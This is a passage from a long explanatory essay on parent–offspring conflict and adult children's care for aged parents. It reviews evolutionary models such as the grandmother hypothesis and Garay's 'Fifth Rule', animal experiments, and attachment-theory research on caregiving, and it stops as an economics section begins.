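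The conflict of interest itself is plausible. In rural Senegal, 16% of children died in their second year if a sibling was born in that year, compared with 4% otherwise. Some of this difference may have other causes, such as an illness that led to early weaning and so to an earlier conception. Haig also cites a study of the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, in which the extra births from short intervals between births more than made up for the extra deaths. Short intervals can therefore increase a mother's number of surviving children while making each child less likely to survive.

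The timing of night waking also fits the theory. Infant sleep becomes more broken after six months, when some mothers would begin to regain fertility, and later settles. Breastfed babies who are not nursed at night sleep longer than those who are, even though both drink human milk. But this difference could also arise if babies simply learn to wake for a reward.

The most specific evidence for Haig's account comes from two rare genetic disorders. Because a mother may have children by several men, an infant's paternal genes are less likely than its maternal genes to be in her later children. Paternal genes should therefore favour taking more from her. Infants with Prader-Willi syndrome, who lack the paternal copy of a cluster of imprinted genes on chromosome 15, suck feebly and sleep a lot. Infants with Angelman syndrome lack the maternal copy and wake often. Both differences fit Haig's prediction,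 but these deletions disturb development in many ways, and their effects on sleep could be by-products. The evidence is suggestive, but his account remains a hypothesis because nobody has shown that wakeful infants delayed their mothers' next birth and survived better as a result.

### Experiments on beetles and rats

With insects, researchers can set the number of young and count the offspring that result. In *Parent–offspring conflict and its outcome under uni- and biparental care*, Sahm, Prang and Steiger (2022) used the burying beetle *Nicrophorus vespilloides*, which raises its larvae on the buried carcass of a small animal. If few eggs hatch, the mother can lay a second clutch on the same carcass. She then often closes the cavity where the first larvae feed.

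The researchers gave mothers 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 newly hatched larvae, on mouse carcasses of three sizes, with or without a male partner. The female laid again in 236 of 544 trials. Mothers that laid again raised more young in total, but they closed the cavity in 145 cases, and in 37 cases the whole first brood died. In a second experiment with 57 single females, larvae were heavier on average when the mother didn't lay again. The interests of the mother and her first larvae therefore appear to differ, as Trivers predicted.

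To see which side the outcome favoured, Sahm and colleagues looked for the smallest brood that kept more than half of the mothers from laying again. This was one larva for single mothers and five for mothers with a partner. In both cases, the mothers that stayed with the small brood raised fewer young than mothers in the control group, which received no larvae and were free to start again. They conclude that the outcome lay closer to the larvae's optimum, and that a male's presence moved it toward the parents'. This counts against the view that parents must win. It also seems to contradict most models of resolution, which predict a compromise or an outcome near the parents' optimum.

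The conclusion depends on having measured the mother's optimum correctly. Sahm and colleagues point out that a small brood may indicate poor conditions or a shortage of sperm, in which case a second clutch would be unlikely to succeed. A male could then make laying again worthwhile by supplying sperm, without changing the larvae's influence. They also counted only reproduction on the current carcass, which could miss harm to later reproduction. As evidence that any such harm is not large, they note that mothers that laid again showed no difference in weight change and that females can produce up to five replacement clutches. Nobody yet knows whether the larvae release a chemical that suppresses laying. The pattern does not hold for all insects, since an earlier study of earwigs found conflict at the egg stage but none after hatching.

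In *Mothers Do Not Show Increased Offspring Avoidance and Elevated Corticosterone Levels*, Cox and Hager (2016) looked for conflict in the behaviour and stress levels of rats and found little evidence of it. They kept ten mothers in standard cages and ten in cages with an upper level that the pups could rarely reach. They expected mothers to retreat upward as pups demanded more milk during weaning, and expected the stress hormone corticosterone to rise, especially in mothers without a refuge.

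Neither happened. Hormone levels were lower during weaning than earlier in lactation, and the type of cage made no significant difference (*p* = 0.52). Pups in the two-level cages begged more as weaning went on, but their mothers used the upper level no more than before. Mothers suckled less when pups begged more, which could mean that the mothers were resisting or that the pups begged because they were getting less milk.

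The study had ten mothers in each group, so it could have missed a modest effect, and the high hormone levels around birth made a later fall likely. Cox and Hager also cite the biologist Patrick Bateson's point that an evolutionary conflict need not produce a behavioural one. If mothers and pups have already evolved stable responses to each other, their optima may differ without any visible struggle. This defence is sound, but if quiet weaning does not count against the theory, noisy weaning alone is weak evidence for it. Researchers can tell whether the theory holds only by measuring what each side gains and loses.

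### Begging in birds

The prediction of a wider zone of conflict for half-siblings can be tested by comparing species. Chicks whose parents will probably not breed together again should have less reason to save resources for later broods, so they should exaggerate their hunger more. In 2016, Shana Caro and colleagues reported this pattern in birds, measuring honesty by how closely begging correlated with need. They also found that begging was less honest where chicks had more siblings to compete with.

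Bebbington and Kingma (2017), in *No evidence that kin selection increases the honesty of begging signals*, accepted Caro and colleagues' finding about competition but rejected their finding about relatedness. Caro and colleagues had treated the divorce of two parents like the death of one, but divorced birds both breed again, and two sets of half-siblings at 1/4 each are worth as much to a chick as one set of full siblings at 1/2. When Bebbington and Kingma calculated expected relatedness using only the chance that both parents would survive, they found no relation between it and honesty in 63 species (*p* = 0.79).

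Their treatment of divorce is itself open to question. Trivers's ratio concerns the additional offspring a parent can raise with the food a chick leaves untaken, not the total number of later siblings. If a divorced mother would use that food for half-siblings, the chick should still count her share at only 1/4. Even so, the original result depended heavily on divorce, which on average made up about half of the measure. The bird evidence supports rivalry among siblings well but does not establish the more distinctive prediction about relatedness.

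### What the theory implies about old parents

Trivers's theory concerns what offspring take from parents and why parents at some point refuse. It still applies when a grown son wants more money or childcare from his mother than she would do best to give him, because she has other children and grandchildren to help. The theory doesn't cover his decision whether to care for her when she is ill, since he is then the one giving.

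The theory also predicts that conflict over investment weakens as the parent ages, because the cost *C* consists mainly of future offspring, and an older mother can expect fewer of them. In the worked example, suppose that the offspring can use no more than 19 units. When each unit has a cost of 1 to the mother's other offspring, her best amount is 9 and the offspring's is 19. When age has reduced that cost to 1/2, her best amount is also 19, and the conflict disappears. If she can have no more young and has no other relatives to help, *C* is zero, and she should give her last offspring whatever still benefits it.

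Hamilton's rule predicts that children will give little to a parent who can no longer reproduce or help. Trivers's theory does not imply a conflict in this case, so neglect of aged parents should not be interpreted as the last stage of weaning conflict. A mother who can no longer reproduce or help adds nothing to her inclusive fitness by accepting care that leaves her daughter with one fewer child. Selection would therefore favour neither giving this care nor demanding it, although the mother may still want it very much.

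## The case that aged parents repay the care they receive

Selection could favour feeding a mother who is past childbearing if she still helps to raise children. If she digs roots for her grandchildren, her survival affects how many of them grow up, and a daughter who keeps her alive may gain more than she gives. Two mathematical models of filial care are based on this idea and on earlier work on why women live so long after their last birth.

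### Why women outlive their fertility

The biologist George Williams suggested in 1957 that selection would favour ending fertility early because late births endangered a mother's life and the lives of the younger children who still depended on her. Chu and Lee (2013), in *On the evolution of intergenerational division of labor, menopause and transfers*, note that later studies discounted this risk as the explanation. In the leading alternative, the grandmother hypothesis, the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and colleagues propose that women evolved long lives after menopause because older women's help enabled their descendants to reproduce more.

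Grandmothers help mainly by shortening the gap between births. A weaned three-year-old still cannot feed itself, and a mother who has to feed it will be slower to have another baby. If the grandmother feeds the child, the next birth can come sooner. Each extra grandchild carries a weight of 1/4 for the grandmother, compared with 1/2 for a child of her own, so two extra grandchildren count as much as one more child.

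Few species live long after they stop reproducing, which is odd if grandmothering is so useful. *Evolutionary stability and the rarity of grandmothering* (2017) argues that selection favors this help only if a female lives long enough after her last birth to bring a weaned grandchild to independence. In a species whose females die soon after their fertility ends, a slightly longer life would not be enough.

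The hypothesis also explains long life better than it explains menopause. In the simulations in *Why does women's fertility end in mid-life?* (2019), lifespans lengthened reliably even when each grandmother could support only one dependent child, but the age at which fertility ended hardly changed.

### Food and knowledge from older men and women

The demographer Ronald Lee generalised the argument in 2003. According to the summary in *Stay social, stay young* (Iannuzzi, Narboux-Nême and colleagues, 2024), his theory holds that selection on survival at a given age depends both on the births still to come and on what a person will still give to the young. The giver may be a parent, a grandparent of either sex or an older sibling. Selection can therefore continue to favour survival after reproduction has ended.

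Davison and Gurven modelled a group that pools its food and shares it according to need. When the group produces less than it needs, fertility falls and mortality rises, gently at first and then more steeply. With one of their settings, a group that meets 80% of its needs keeps about 95% of its maximum fertility, and a group that meets half of them keeps about 81%. For each age, they increased the food produced at that age and calculated how much faster the group would grow. They discounted each result according to the producer's average relatedness to the group, and again according to how reliably people who received food when young give it when older.

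At forty, hunter-gatherers have few births ahead of them, but they still have 45% of their contributions through food to make, and at fifty they have 24% left. Chimpanzees have 7% left at forty and 2% at fifty.

These percentages measure the timing of the contributions but not their size. In their main comparison of size, Davison and Gurven assumed a relatedness of 1/2 and perfect cooperation, whereas relatedness within the sharing groups of two forager peoples averages about 0.2. They call the work a proof of concept and accept that a large surplus may bring no advantage where kinship and cooperation are weak. Small-scale farmers produce more surplus in later life than hunter-gatherers do, but their food adds slightly less to fitness because their survival and fertility are already higher and have less room to improve.

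Older people also pass on knowledge, which Davison and Gurven model through the effect of teaching on how much food the pupil later produces. Grandfathers may contribute the most in this way. Garay and colleagues cite hunter-gatherers of North America's eastern boreal forests, among whom older men know a great deal about where resources are and how to travel. Garay and colleagues apply their model to grandfathers as well, since older men also seldom have more children.

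### Why this is not yet a theory of filial care

This explains why elders help, but not why anyone should help them. Suppose that an old woman finds her own food and gives what is left to her grandchildren. Her daughter already benefits from this, and gains nothing by giving her mother food unless it brings more help than she would otherwise have had.

Chu and Lee point out that a grandmother's survival helps grandchildren who are alive now, whereas a gift of food immediately leaves the daughter with less for her own reproduction. If all she can expect in return is similar treatment from her own children decades later, a gene for such giving could hardly spread. A theory of filial care therefore has to explain how the gift lets the older woman do more. In Chu and Lee's model it frees her time, and in Garay and colleagues' model it keeps her alive.

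### A daughter who feeds her mother in return for childcare

Chu and Lee (cited by Garay and colleagues as Cyrus and Lee) model life in three stages: childhood, young adulthood and old age. Adults split their time between finding food and caring for children. They use the food to maintain themselves, bear children and feed the young, and a child's chance of survival depends on how much food and care time it receives.

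The model starts with younger and older adults both foraging and caring for children. Selection then favours specialisation in the task each group is relatively better at, which economists call comparative advantage. Older women do more of the childcare and younger women more of the foraging. In the next stage, older women give up bearing children, which takes more energy for them than for their daughters, and spend the time on childcare instead. Eventually an older woman has no births and forages only for her own food, so she can give more care only if someone else feeds her.

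A daughter might feed her aged mother because this frees the older woman to look after the grandchildren. Suppose the mother finds half a basket of food an hour and the daughter finds a whole one. By giving her mother a basket, the daughter gives up an hour's work and saves her mother two. If the mother spends those two hours on childcare, the grandchildren lose a basket of food and gain two hours of care. They benefit if they need the care more than the food.

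The argument works only if the mother is past menopause. If she could still bear children, she might use the extra food to have another baby. The daughter would then have given up food for a brother or sister when she could have used it more efficiently to bear a child of her own. After menopause, the extra food in the model can only free the mother's time for her grandchildren. Chu and Lee conclude that care for aged parents could evolve only after menopause had evolved.

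A gene for such giving also has to spread while it is still rare. At first only about half of a carrier's children inherit it, and the others benefit from the grandmother's time without feeding her. Chu and Lee therefore assume that the arrangement still pays off when only half of the grown children take part. They think this is most likely in small, closely related groups, because in larger ones more of the benefit goes to people without the gene.

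The division of labour in the model does not fit foragers exactly. Chu and Lee acknowledge a study in which younger women tended to stay in camp with their children while older women went out for food. They reply that very old women turn to minding children once foraging becomes too hard, and that showing this would require a model with three adult ages.

### A daughter who keeps her mother alive

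Garay and colleagues object that Chu and Lee did not consider the trade-off between supporting a parent and one's own survival or fertility. They model whether selection could favour the rule "During your reproductive period, give some of your resources to your post-fertile parents" when obeying it means having fewer children or dying sooner. They call it the Fifth Rule, after the commandment to honour one's father and mother. A family may pass it on through genes or upbringing.

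Garay and colleagues work with the Leslie matrix, a table that demographers use to calculate a population's future size from its present one. It sorts people into age classes. The top row gives the number of children born to a person in each class, and the entries below give the chance of surviving from each class to the next. Multiplying the table by the number of people now in each class gives the number in each class one time step later. Over many steps, a family normally settles into growing by a constant factor, *λ*, which Garay and colleagues treat as its fitness. A type of family with a higher *λ* will eventually outnumber one with a lower *λ*.

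The smallest version of the model includes only children and mothers. With two values from Garay and colleagues' numerical example, each mother has 6 children and each child has a 0.45 chance of growing up. One mother is therefore followed two steps later by 6 × 0.45 = 2.7 mothers, so the population's growth factor per step, *λ*, is the square root of 2.7, or about 1.64. Grandmothers no longer give birth, but their help can raise a child's chance of growing up, while supporting them can lower the number of children each mother has.

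The Fifth Rule spreads, according to the model, when

*a*₂₁ × *ω*₂ × (*b* − *ω*₃) > *ω̄*₁.

The symbols have these meanings:

- *a*₂₁ is how effectively a grandparent's help raises the survival of grandchildren;
- *ω*₂ is the survival rate of parents;
- *b* is how effective support from grown children can be, at most, in keeping a grandparent alive (it is not the *b* of Hamilton's rule);
- *ω*₃ is the survival rate of grandparents who receive no support;
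- *ω̄*₁ is the average survival rate of children.

An inequality of this form follows from two simple assumptions. The first is that a mother's number of children falls in proportion to the resources she gives away, so giving away 1% means having 1% fewer children. The second is that the grandmother's survival rises linearly from *ω*₃ with no support to *b* with full support. The first 1% of support then raises a child's chance of survival by 1% of the left-hand side. The family has more surviving children only if this gain exceeds 1% of the children's original survival rate.

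The calculation is correct only if *ω̄*₁ includes the benefits provided by grandmothers who survive without support. The article's definition of *ω̄*₁ does not make clear whether it does.

Garay and colleagues set *ω*₂ at 0.62, *ω*₃ at 0.25 and child survival at 0.45 in their example. With invented values of 1.4 for *a*₂₁ and 0.85 for *b*, the left-hand side is 1.4 × 0.62 × 0.60 = 0.52, which exceeds 0.45, so the condition holds. A mother who gives 5% of her resources has 5.7 children instead of 6, but each child's survival rises from 0.45 to about 0.476, so she raises 2.71 children instead of 2.70. The best share to give is about 7%, and she does worse by giving more than about 14% than by giving nothing.

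If grandmothers were hardier, so that half of them survived without support, more of the support would be wasted on those who would have lived anyway. With *ω*₃ at 0.5, the left-hand side falls to 1.4 × 0.62 × 0.35 = 0.30 and the condition fails. A mother who gives 5% now raises about 2.65 children instead of 2.70. This comparison slightly favors the rule, because hardier grandmothers would also have raised child survival above 0.45.

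On these assumptions, the left-hand side is the rise in child survival that full support for grandmothers would bring, and it has to exceed the current survival rate. Full support would therefore have to more than double child survival, which is impossible where more than half of children already grow up.

Garay and colleagues' numerical results also show that convex benefits and concave costs favour the evolution of support, while linear ones do not. In the usual sense of these terms, each further unit of help then does more good than the last and adds less to the cost. This may be realistic in some families. Two meals a week will not make a frail woman fit to watch a toddler, though daily meals might, and a daughter who already cooks for five loses little by cooking for six. Support also evolves more easily when grandparents increase the number of births as well as the survival of children.

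According to the article's abstract, the rule will spread even if supporting aged parents considerably lowers the caregivers' own survival or fertility, provided that it radically increases the survival of grandchildren. The wording in the results section is more cautious, with a slight cost and a sufficient gain, and it better describes what the simple condition allows. The model shows that costly care for parents can evolve, but whether it did depends on how much grandparents actually helped, which fieldwork would have to establish.

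### When a parent can no longer help

If selection favours care because parents repay it, it should favour ending that care once they no longer can. A grandmother who is bedridden or has severe dementia no longer looks after children or teaches anyone. In both models, supporting her uses resources and brings no benefit, yet this is when many parents receive the most care.

Garay and colleagues accept that grandparents today do not necessarily help their families to grow, but reply that selection may have produced an innate tendency to honour parents, which persists in conditions that would no longer favour it. They also concede that their theory cannot fully explain moral commandments, because these are unconditional and an evolved behaviour is adaptive only under certain conditions.

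The reply is plausible for a healthy grandmother in a rich country, where nearly all children survive with or without her. It is weaker for a bedridden grandmother, because there were helpless old people in the past too. Suppose that caring for a mother gains a daughter 0.05 of a child in each of ten years when the mother is useful, then loses her 0.1 in a final year when the mother is helpless. A daughter who always cares gains 0.4 overall, much more than one who never cares, but one who stops after ten years gains 0.5. Selection should favour stopping unless it has some disadvantage of its own. For example, the daughter might misjudge an illness from which her mother would have recovered, or her own children might learn from her to abandon their parents too early.

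The reply is also hard to refute, because neglect of parents who cannot help supports the model, while care for them can be explained by the innate tendency. To make the reply testable, its defenders would have to say in advance what the tendency responds to. If it is unconditional, care should depend on a parent's need, not usefulness. If it responds to signs that once went with usefulness, such as the presence of small grandchildren or a mother's vigour, care should follow those signs even where grandparents no longer affect child survival. They also need a prediction that distinguishes each version from lifelong attachment or a taught duty, either of which could produce devoted care for a helpless parent. If they explain care in a parent's last year by saying that helplessness used to be brief or hard to recognise, records from small-scale societies could show whether it was.

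Researchers have since measured what grandmothers contribute in many societies and tested Garay's model on British families. But these studies can support the claim that aged parents repay the care they receive only if some possible results would count against it.

### Brothers and sisters who want different things

In Garay's model, the whole family follows one rule and the family's growth is its fitness, so family members cannot disagree. Applying Hamilton's rule to each person separately reintroduces the conflict. The argument below applies the rule this way and is not a result of either model.

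A grandmother is related by 1/4 to each of her grandchildren, so other things being equal she should help wherever her help does the most good. Her daughter is related by 1/2 to her own children but by 1/4 to the children of a full sister or brother. The daughter should therefore want her mother's help for her own children unless it would do more than twice as much good for her sibling's children. If the siblings have different fathers, she is related to her nephews and nieces by 1/8, and the help would have to do them more than four times as much good.

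Suppose that a season of the grandmother's help would save an average of 0.03 of a child in her elder daughter's household and 0.05 in her younger daughter's. The grandmother does better by going to the younger (0.05/4 against 0.03/4). The elder daughter does better if her mother stays with her, because 0.03/2 = 0.015 is more than 0.05/4 = 0.0125. This resembles the conflict Trivers described between siblings over a mother's milk, except that the siblings are now adults who want her help for their own children.

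The same weights produce a dispute over who should look after the grandmother. Suppose that feeding her for some years would leave the elder daughter with 0.3 fewer children, and that the grandmother would divide the resulting help equally between the two households. How many extra grandchildren must the help save in total before each woman does better if the elder daughter feeds the grandmother?

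| | Weight given to the elder daughter's children | Weight given to the younger daughter's children | Extra grandchildren needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger daughter | 1/4 | 1/2 | more than 0.2 |
| Grandmother | 1/4 | 1/4 | more than 0.3 |
| Elder daughter | 1/2 | 1/4 | more than 0.4 |

If the help would save 0.35 of a grandchild, the grandmother and the younger daughter both benefit when the elder daughter provides the food, but the elder daughter does not. The younger daughter would refuse for the same reason if it were up to her to provide it. Each sister does better if the other helps, so their mother may go without care that would have given her more grandchildren.

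A grandmother could prevent this by giving more time to whichever daughter feeds her. If all the help went to the elder daughter's children, the elder daughter would gain whenever that help added more than 0.3 of a grandchild, the same threshold as her mother's. Selection might therefore favour grandmothers who reward the child who cares for them, even though they are equally related to all their grandchildren. The calculation assumes that every grandchild is genetically related to the grandmother, which is less certain for a son's children.

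## The case that lifelong attachment moves adult children to care

Many people look after a parent who can no longer do anything for them in return. The attachment account attributes this to a bond that forms in infancy and lasts into adulthood.

### The infant's bond to a protector

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby set out attachment theory in three volumes published between 1969 and 1980. He wanted to explain why young primates stay close to their mothers, especially in unfamiliar places, and cling to them when threatened. An infant that doesn't hold on gets left behind when its mother flees through the trees from a predator.

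Bowlby proposed that infants have an attachment system, a set of motives that makes them seek a familiar protector when afraid and calms them once the protector responds. Shaver, Mikulincer and colleagues (2016), in *A Lifespan Perspective on Attachment and Care for Others*, point out that human babies still have the grasping reflex that let their ancestors cling to their mother's fur, although their attachment system takes months to develop. The infant's bond is fairly easy to explain in evolutionary terms, because selection on survival is strongest before the age of reproduction. It is less obvious why the bond should last into middle age.

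Bowlby believed that attachment lasts, though it changes. A frightened toddler has to reach its mother, whereas an adult may feel safer just by thinking of her. *Attachment and Aged Care* (Karantzas and Simpson, 2015) explains that occasional visits and telephone calls reinforce this feeling, so a bond can stay strong between people who live far apart.

Some experiments suggest that adult attachment involves seeking protection as well as feeling affection. Mikulincer, Gillath and Shaver asked people whom they turned to for protection and support, then showed them threatening words, such as "failure" or "separation", too briefly for them to notice. Reaction times indicated that the names of these protectors came to mind more readily after a threatening word than after a neutral one, while the names of other people they were close to did not. Shaver and Mikulincer (2004), in *Attachment in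 the later years*, conclude that attachment figures are special individuals people turn to when they need protection.

It is less certain how often a parent still has this role for a child of fifty. Adult children tend to place their parents in the inner circle when researchers ask them to map their relationships by closeness. But young adults in one such study also placed their own small children there, and parents rarely rely on small children for protection. The maps therefore show who matters to people, but not necessarily who makes them feel safe.

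### Secure, anxious and avoidant attachment

The psychologist Mary Ainsworth and her colleagues developed the Strange Situation, a procedure for comparing infants' bonds with their caregivers. A caregiver twice leaves a child of 12 to 18 months for three minutes. When the caregiver returns, secure infants seek comfort and soon settle, anxious infants seek comfort but stay upset, and avoidant infants turn away. Ainsworth's group found that two dimensions, anxiety and avoidance, underlie the three patterns.

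Psychologists measure the same dimensions in adults, usually by questionnaire. People high in anxiety fear rejection and want constant reassurance, while people high in avoidance prefer to rely on themselves and keep others at a distance. Secure people score low on both. Typical items are "I want to merge completely with another person" for anxiety and "I am nervous when partners get too close to me" for avoidance. These items suit romantic partners better than parents and their adult children, and Karantzas and Simpson warn that versions reworded for ageing families have often been unreliable.

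Another method is the Adult Attachment Interview, in which people describe their childhood relationships with their parents. Interviewers consider how coherent the description is as well as what happened. A person who had a hard childhood can therefore count as secure if they can talk about it clearly.

### Cicirelli's extension to ageing parents

The American psychologist Victor Cicirelli applied Bowlby's theory to the care of old parents in work published from 1983 onward. He reasoned that if a parent is still an attachment figure, the parent's illness threatens the child with loss and so activates the child's attachment system. An infant in that state would seek comfort from its mother, but an adult whose mother is ill can best keep her near by keeping her alive. The adult therefore nurses her and takes her to the doctor, which Cicirelli called protective behaviour.

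He wrote a 16-item scale to measure how strongly daughters were attached to their mothers, covering love, security, distress at separation and joy at reunion. One item reads "The thought of losing my mother is deeply disturbing to me." According to Karantzas and Simpson, his studies of 1983 and 1993 found that more strongly attached daughters gave their mothers more care and felt less burden, meaning the physical, emotional and financial strain of caring. Pohl and colleagues also found in 1995 that more attached daughters gave more care.

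Cicirelli's 1993 study found that daughters who felt more attached or more obligated to their parents gave more help. Daughters who felt more obligated also reported more burden, while more attached daughters reported less. The two motives are not fully separate, however. Cassie (2021), in *Factors Associated with Attachment and Care Decisions*, found that carers with more avoidant attachment also felt less filial responsibility.

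Karantzas and Simpson argue that a very high score on Cicirelli's scale may indicate anxious attachment, because a secure daughter would be distressed by her mother's decline but would already have begun to come to terms with it. This is a reasonable reading of the items, but it can't fully explain Cicirelli's results. Most later studies that measured anxiety directly linked it to less care or found no link, whereas high scores on his scale went with more care. The scale probably also measures ordinary affection. If so, the results show that daughters help mothers they love, which nearly every account of filial care would predict, but they don't show whether fear of loss motivates them.

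### Later studies of care and burden

Much of the later research is weaker than it looks. A 2013 systematic review by Karantzas, Simpson and two colleagues found 149 purported studies of attachment in the care of old people, but only 26%, or about 39, had measured attachment styles. Many of the others had measured affection or emotional closeness. *Intergenerational relationships and caregiving burden among family caregivers of older adults*, a review of studies from 2012 to 2022, similarly reports that researchers rarely define the relationships they study.

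The studies that measured attachment styles generally found that insecure adult children gave less care and felt more burden, depression and stress. In *The Role of Attachment in Current and Future Parent Caregiving*, Karantzas, Evans and Foddy (2010) surveyed 119 adult children and 148 older parents from other families. Attachment was related to present care, future care and burden in both groups, even after the researchers allowed for demographic differences. Avoidant children in particular were unwilling to provide care in the future.

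Avoidance also seems to affect where parents live. Markiewicz, Reis and Gold found in 1997 that avoidant children were more likely to place a parent in residential care, while secure children were more likely to keep the parent at home. Cassie also linked avoidance to residential placement among 128 people caring for older parents, but found no relation between anxiety and placement. She used a convenience sample of people who were already carers, so her study cannot show why other children never took on the role.

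The evidence is less consistent about practical help. Carpenter (2001), in *Attachment bonds between adult daughters and their older mothers*, studied 80 daughters, half of them African American and half European American, caring for mothers who lived in the community. Neither security nor anxiety was related to how much practical care the daughters gave. Karantzas and Simpson cite this study as evidence that anxious children give less practical help and less emotional support, but only the claim about emotional support fits Carpenter's own account. Practical care matters most to an evolutionary explanation because food and nursing can keep a parent alive and usually place the greatest burden on the carer.

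Circumstances can matter as much as affection in how much adult children help their parents. In *Filial Role Enactment by Adult Children*, Hamon (1992) studied a random sample of 144 pairs of elderly parents and adult children and found that the link between a child's affection and the help given depended on how far away the parent lived. Help also depended on whether the parent was married and on the combination of the child's sex and the parent's health. Her full statistical model accounted for 63.2% of the variation in help, a large share for a study of this kind, but affection was only one of the factors in the model.

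### Does the attachment come before the care?

Nearly all of these studies are cross-sectional, meaning they measured attachment and care at the same time. The two could be correlated because attached children give more care, because giving care strengthens attachment, or because cheerful people describe both their relationships and their own helpfulness favourably.

Pruchno, Peters and colleagues, in *Attachment among adult children and their institutionalized parents*, modelled the relation in nearly the opposite direction to Cicirelli. They studied 424 adult children whose parents lived in long-term care facilities. In their model, the amount of help a child gave predicted guilt about the parent, and guilt and the parent's mood together predicted attachment. The model fits the familiar experience that visiting a mother in a home every week makes her condition harder to put out of mind.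 But data collected at one time cannot establish the direction of cause, either in this model or in Cicirelli's path from attachment to help.

Longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time, are better suited to the question. Karachaliou, O’Dea and Monin (2025), in *The Role of Attachment Security in Adult Children’s Caregiving for Parents*, surveyed 150 parents in the early stages of cognitive impairment and one adult child of each, then repeated the survey a year later. At the start, children who were more avoidant saw caregiving less positively, while anxiety made no difference. Neither avoidance nor anxiety predicted how positively they saw it a year later.

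This result is only modest evidence against the idea that attachment shapes the experience of caring over time, because a year is short in the course of dementia and the study measured what children thought about caring, not how much of it they did. An earlier longitudinal study, by Perren and colleagues in 2007, found that insecure attachment was associated with an increase in problem behaviours in people with dementia, but the carers were spouses. The claim that attachment causes children to give more care therefore still rests on cross-sectional evidence.

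### Seeking care and giving it

The main theoretical difficulty is that attachment evolved to obtain care. It makes an infant cry, cling and follow, none of which helps a sick mother. Bowlby himself attributed care for others to a separate caregiving system, which moves people to relieve another person's distress or need. Its typical form is a parent's response to a child. Shaver and colleagues suppose that this system evolved because it helped children and other relatives to survive and reproduce. If so, an old parent would be an unlikely target.

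Cicirelli explains adult children's care for a parent as attachment behaviour, a way of staying close to a protector. The rival explanation is that a parent's suffering activates the child's caregiving system, as anyone else's would. Karantzas and Simpson consider the two explanations equally plausible, and when they wrote, nobody had tested Cicirelli's assumption.

The answers make different predictions. Suppose one father has a dangerous heart condition that causes no discomfort, and another has back pain that is harmless. Adult children should give more attention to the first father if they care mainly to avoid losing a parent, and to the second if they respond mainly to distress. Most illnesses in old age are both painful and dangerous, so researchers cannot distinguish the two motives with ordinary surveys of carers.

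Most studies find that anxiously attached people give less care than others, or no more. This fits poorly with Cicirelli's theory, which would lead one to expect them to do the most to protect an ailing parent, since they most fear losing their attachment figures. Karantzas and Simpson suggest that the attachment and caregiving systems are both easily aroused in anxious people, who swing between helping compulsively and seeking comfort from the parent they are supposed to be helping. Braun and colleagues did find that anxious spouses gave compulsive care in older couples facing cancer. The explanation may be right, but it weakens the theory, because fear of loss could then produce either more care or less.

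Theorists who favour the caregiving system instead think that secure attachment helps people care for others, because secure people can calm themselves and so have attention to spare, and because they have learned from their own parents what good care looks like. In experiments by Johnson and colleagues, infants watched a large oval and a small one that stood for a parent and child. Securely attached infants looked longer when the large oval failed to respond to the small one's distress, which suggests surprise. These infants seem to expect care from others, but Shaver and colleagues concede that it is still unclear how this expectation leads to a readiness to give care.

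A general readiness to help also does not explain why people look after their own parents and not their neighbours'. The two answers can be combined if attachment determines whose distress a person notices and cannot ignore, while the caregiving system produces the help. Someone who has turned to her mother for fifty years will probably notice at once when her mother sounds weaker than usual on the telephone.

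*Filial Maturity and Caregiving to Aging Parents* describes how adult children gradually realise that their parents have needs of their own and can no longer fully protect them. Shaver and Mikulincer describe a role reversal in which the parent begins to rely on the child for security. If the relationship was insecure, they expect old grievances to come up at this point, but they also think the change can give both sides a chance to repair the relationship.

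The data on this reversal are hard to interpret. Steele, Phibbs and Woods separated mothers with dementia from their daughters for 45 to 60 minutes and watched them reunite. Mothers whose daughters had described their own childhoods more coherently were more responsive and sought more contact, even after the researchers adjusted for the severity of the dementia. But Shaver and Mikulincer note that nobody could tell which woman was acting as the protector, and that the interviews had covered the daughters' current care for their mothers as well as their childhoods.

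A recent survey suggests that the reversal is often incomplete. In *The Role of Attachment in Emotional Support Provision in Adult Child–Parent Relationships*, Carasso, Segel-Karpas and Estlein (2026) surveyed 104 parent–child pairs in Israel. The parents were 68 on average and the children 36. Parents gave more emotional support when their child was more insecure than they were, even if they were very insecure themselves. Children gave more support to an insecure parent only if their own insecurity was fairly low. We would expect this if the caregiving system responds more readily to one's own child than to one's parent.

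The survey probably favoured good relationships, because each participant chose which parent or child would take part. It also relied on people's ratings of their own supportiveness. Most of the parents were not yet dependent, and the difference between the generations might shrink once a parent became seriously ill.

### Why the bond might outlast childhood

Even if attachment does move adults to care for their parents, we might expect selection to have favored a bond that faded once the child had grown up. Suppose that a strong bond raises an infant's chance of growing up by five percentage points, and that an infant who grows up has three children on average. The bond then adds an average of 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 children. If it later leads a daughter to care for her old mother, and this care reduces the average by 0.05, the bond still adds 0.10 overall. But a bond that faded in adulthood would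 add the full 0.15.

One plausible reason the attachment did not fade in adulthood is that parents tend to need care late in their children's reproductive lives. A woman whose mother needs nursing is often in her forties or later, with few births ahead of her, so selection against the bond at that age would be weak. Some selection would remain, because time spent caring for her mother may be taken from her children and grandchildren.

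The second reason is that the same capacity may support other bonds, such as adults' attachment to their partners. If the feelings and hormones behind the two bonds overlap, selection could not easily weaken the tie to parents without weakening the tie to a partner. There is little direct evidence for either reason. Bowlby's explanation of why infants become attached is much stronger than any explanation of why the attachment lasts into middle age.

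### Helpless parents and dutiful children

The attachment account is most useful for explaining care that a parent can't repay. Under the models of repayment, a daughter has no reason to feed a mother with severe dementia, but an attached daughter does, because her mother is still the person she has always turned to. Attachment also explains why two children who are equally related to a parent and equally able to benefit from her help may treat her very differently. The account predicts that children will care for whoever protected them when they were young, which researchers can test by studying adopted children and stepchildren.

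Lifelong attachment explains care for helpless parents less completely than it may seem to. If a securely attached daughter gradually accepts that her mother can't protect her and begins to prepare for the loss, her wish to keep her protector alive should weaken during the years when her mother needs the most care. Cicirelli's theory would then have to be supplemented to explain why the daughter still provides that care. Memories of the mother as she used to be might sustain the bond, or compassion might replace it.

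The account also does little to explain why some children care for parents they don't feel close to. A man may feel little for his father and still drive him to hospital every week. Carpenter's finding that practical care was unrelated to attachment suggests that such people are not rare. In some families, care may depend more on the parent's expectations than on the child's attachment. Karantzas and Simpson report that anxiously attached parents believed more strongly that children owe their parents care, and that this belief, together with the parents' attachment, predicted how much care they sought.

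## Altruism or exchange: economic accounts of support for parents

People who don't feel close to a parent may still help because the parent collects the grandchildren from school, or because they expect to inherit the house. Since the 1970s economists have tried to find out how much of the help in families comes from concern for the other person and how much is given in exchange for something. The answer matters for the evolutionary puzzle, because people who help only to get something in return have no reason to nurse a parent who can no longer give anything back.

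### Becker's model of altruism
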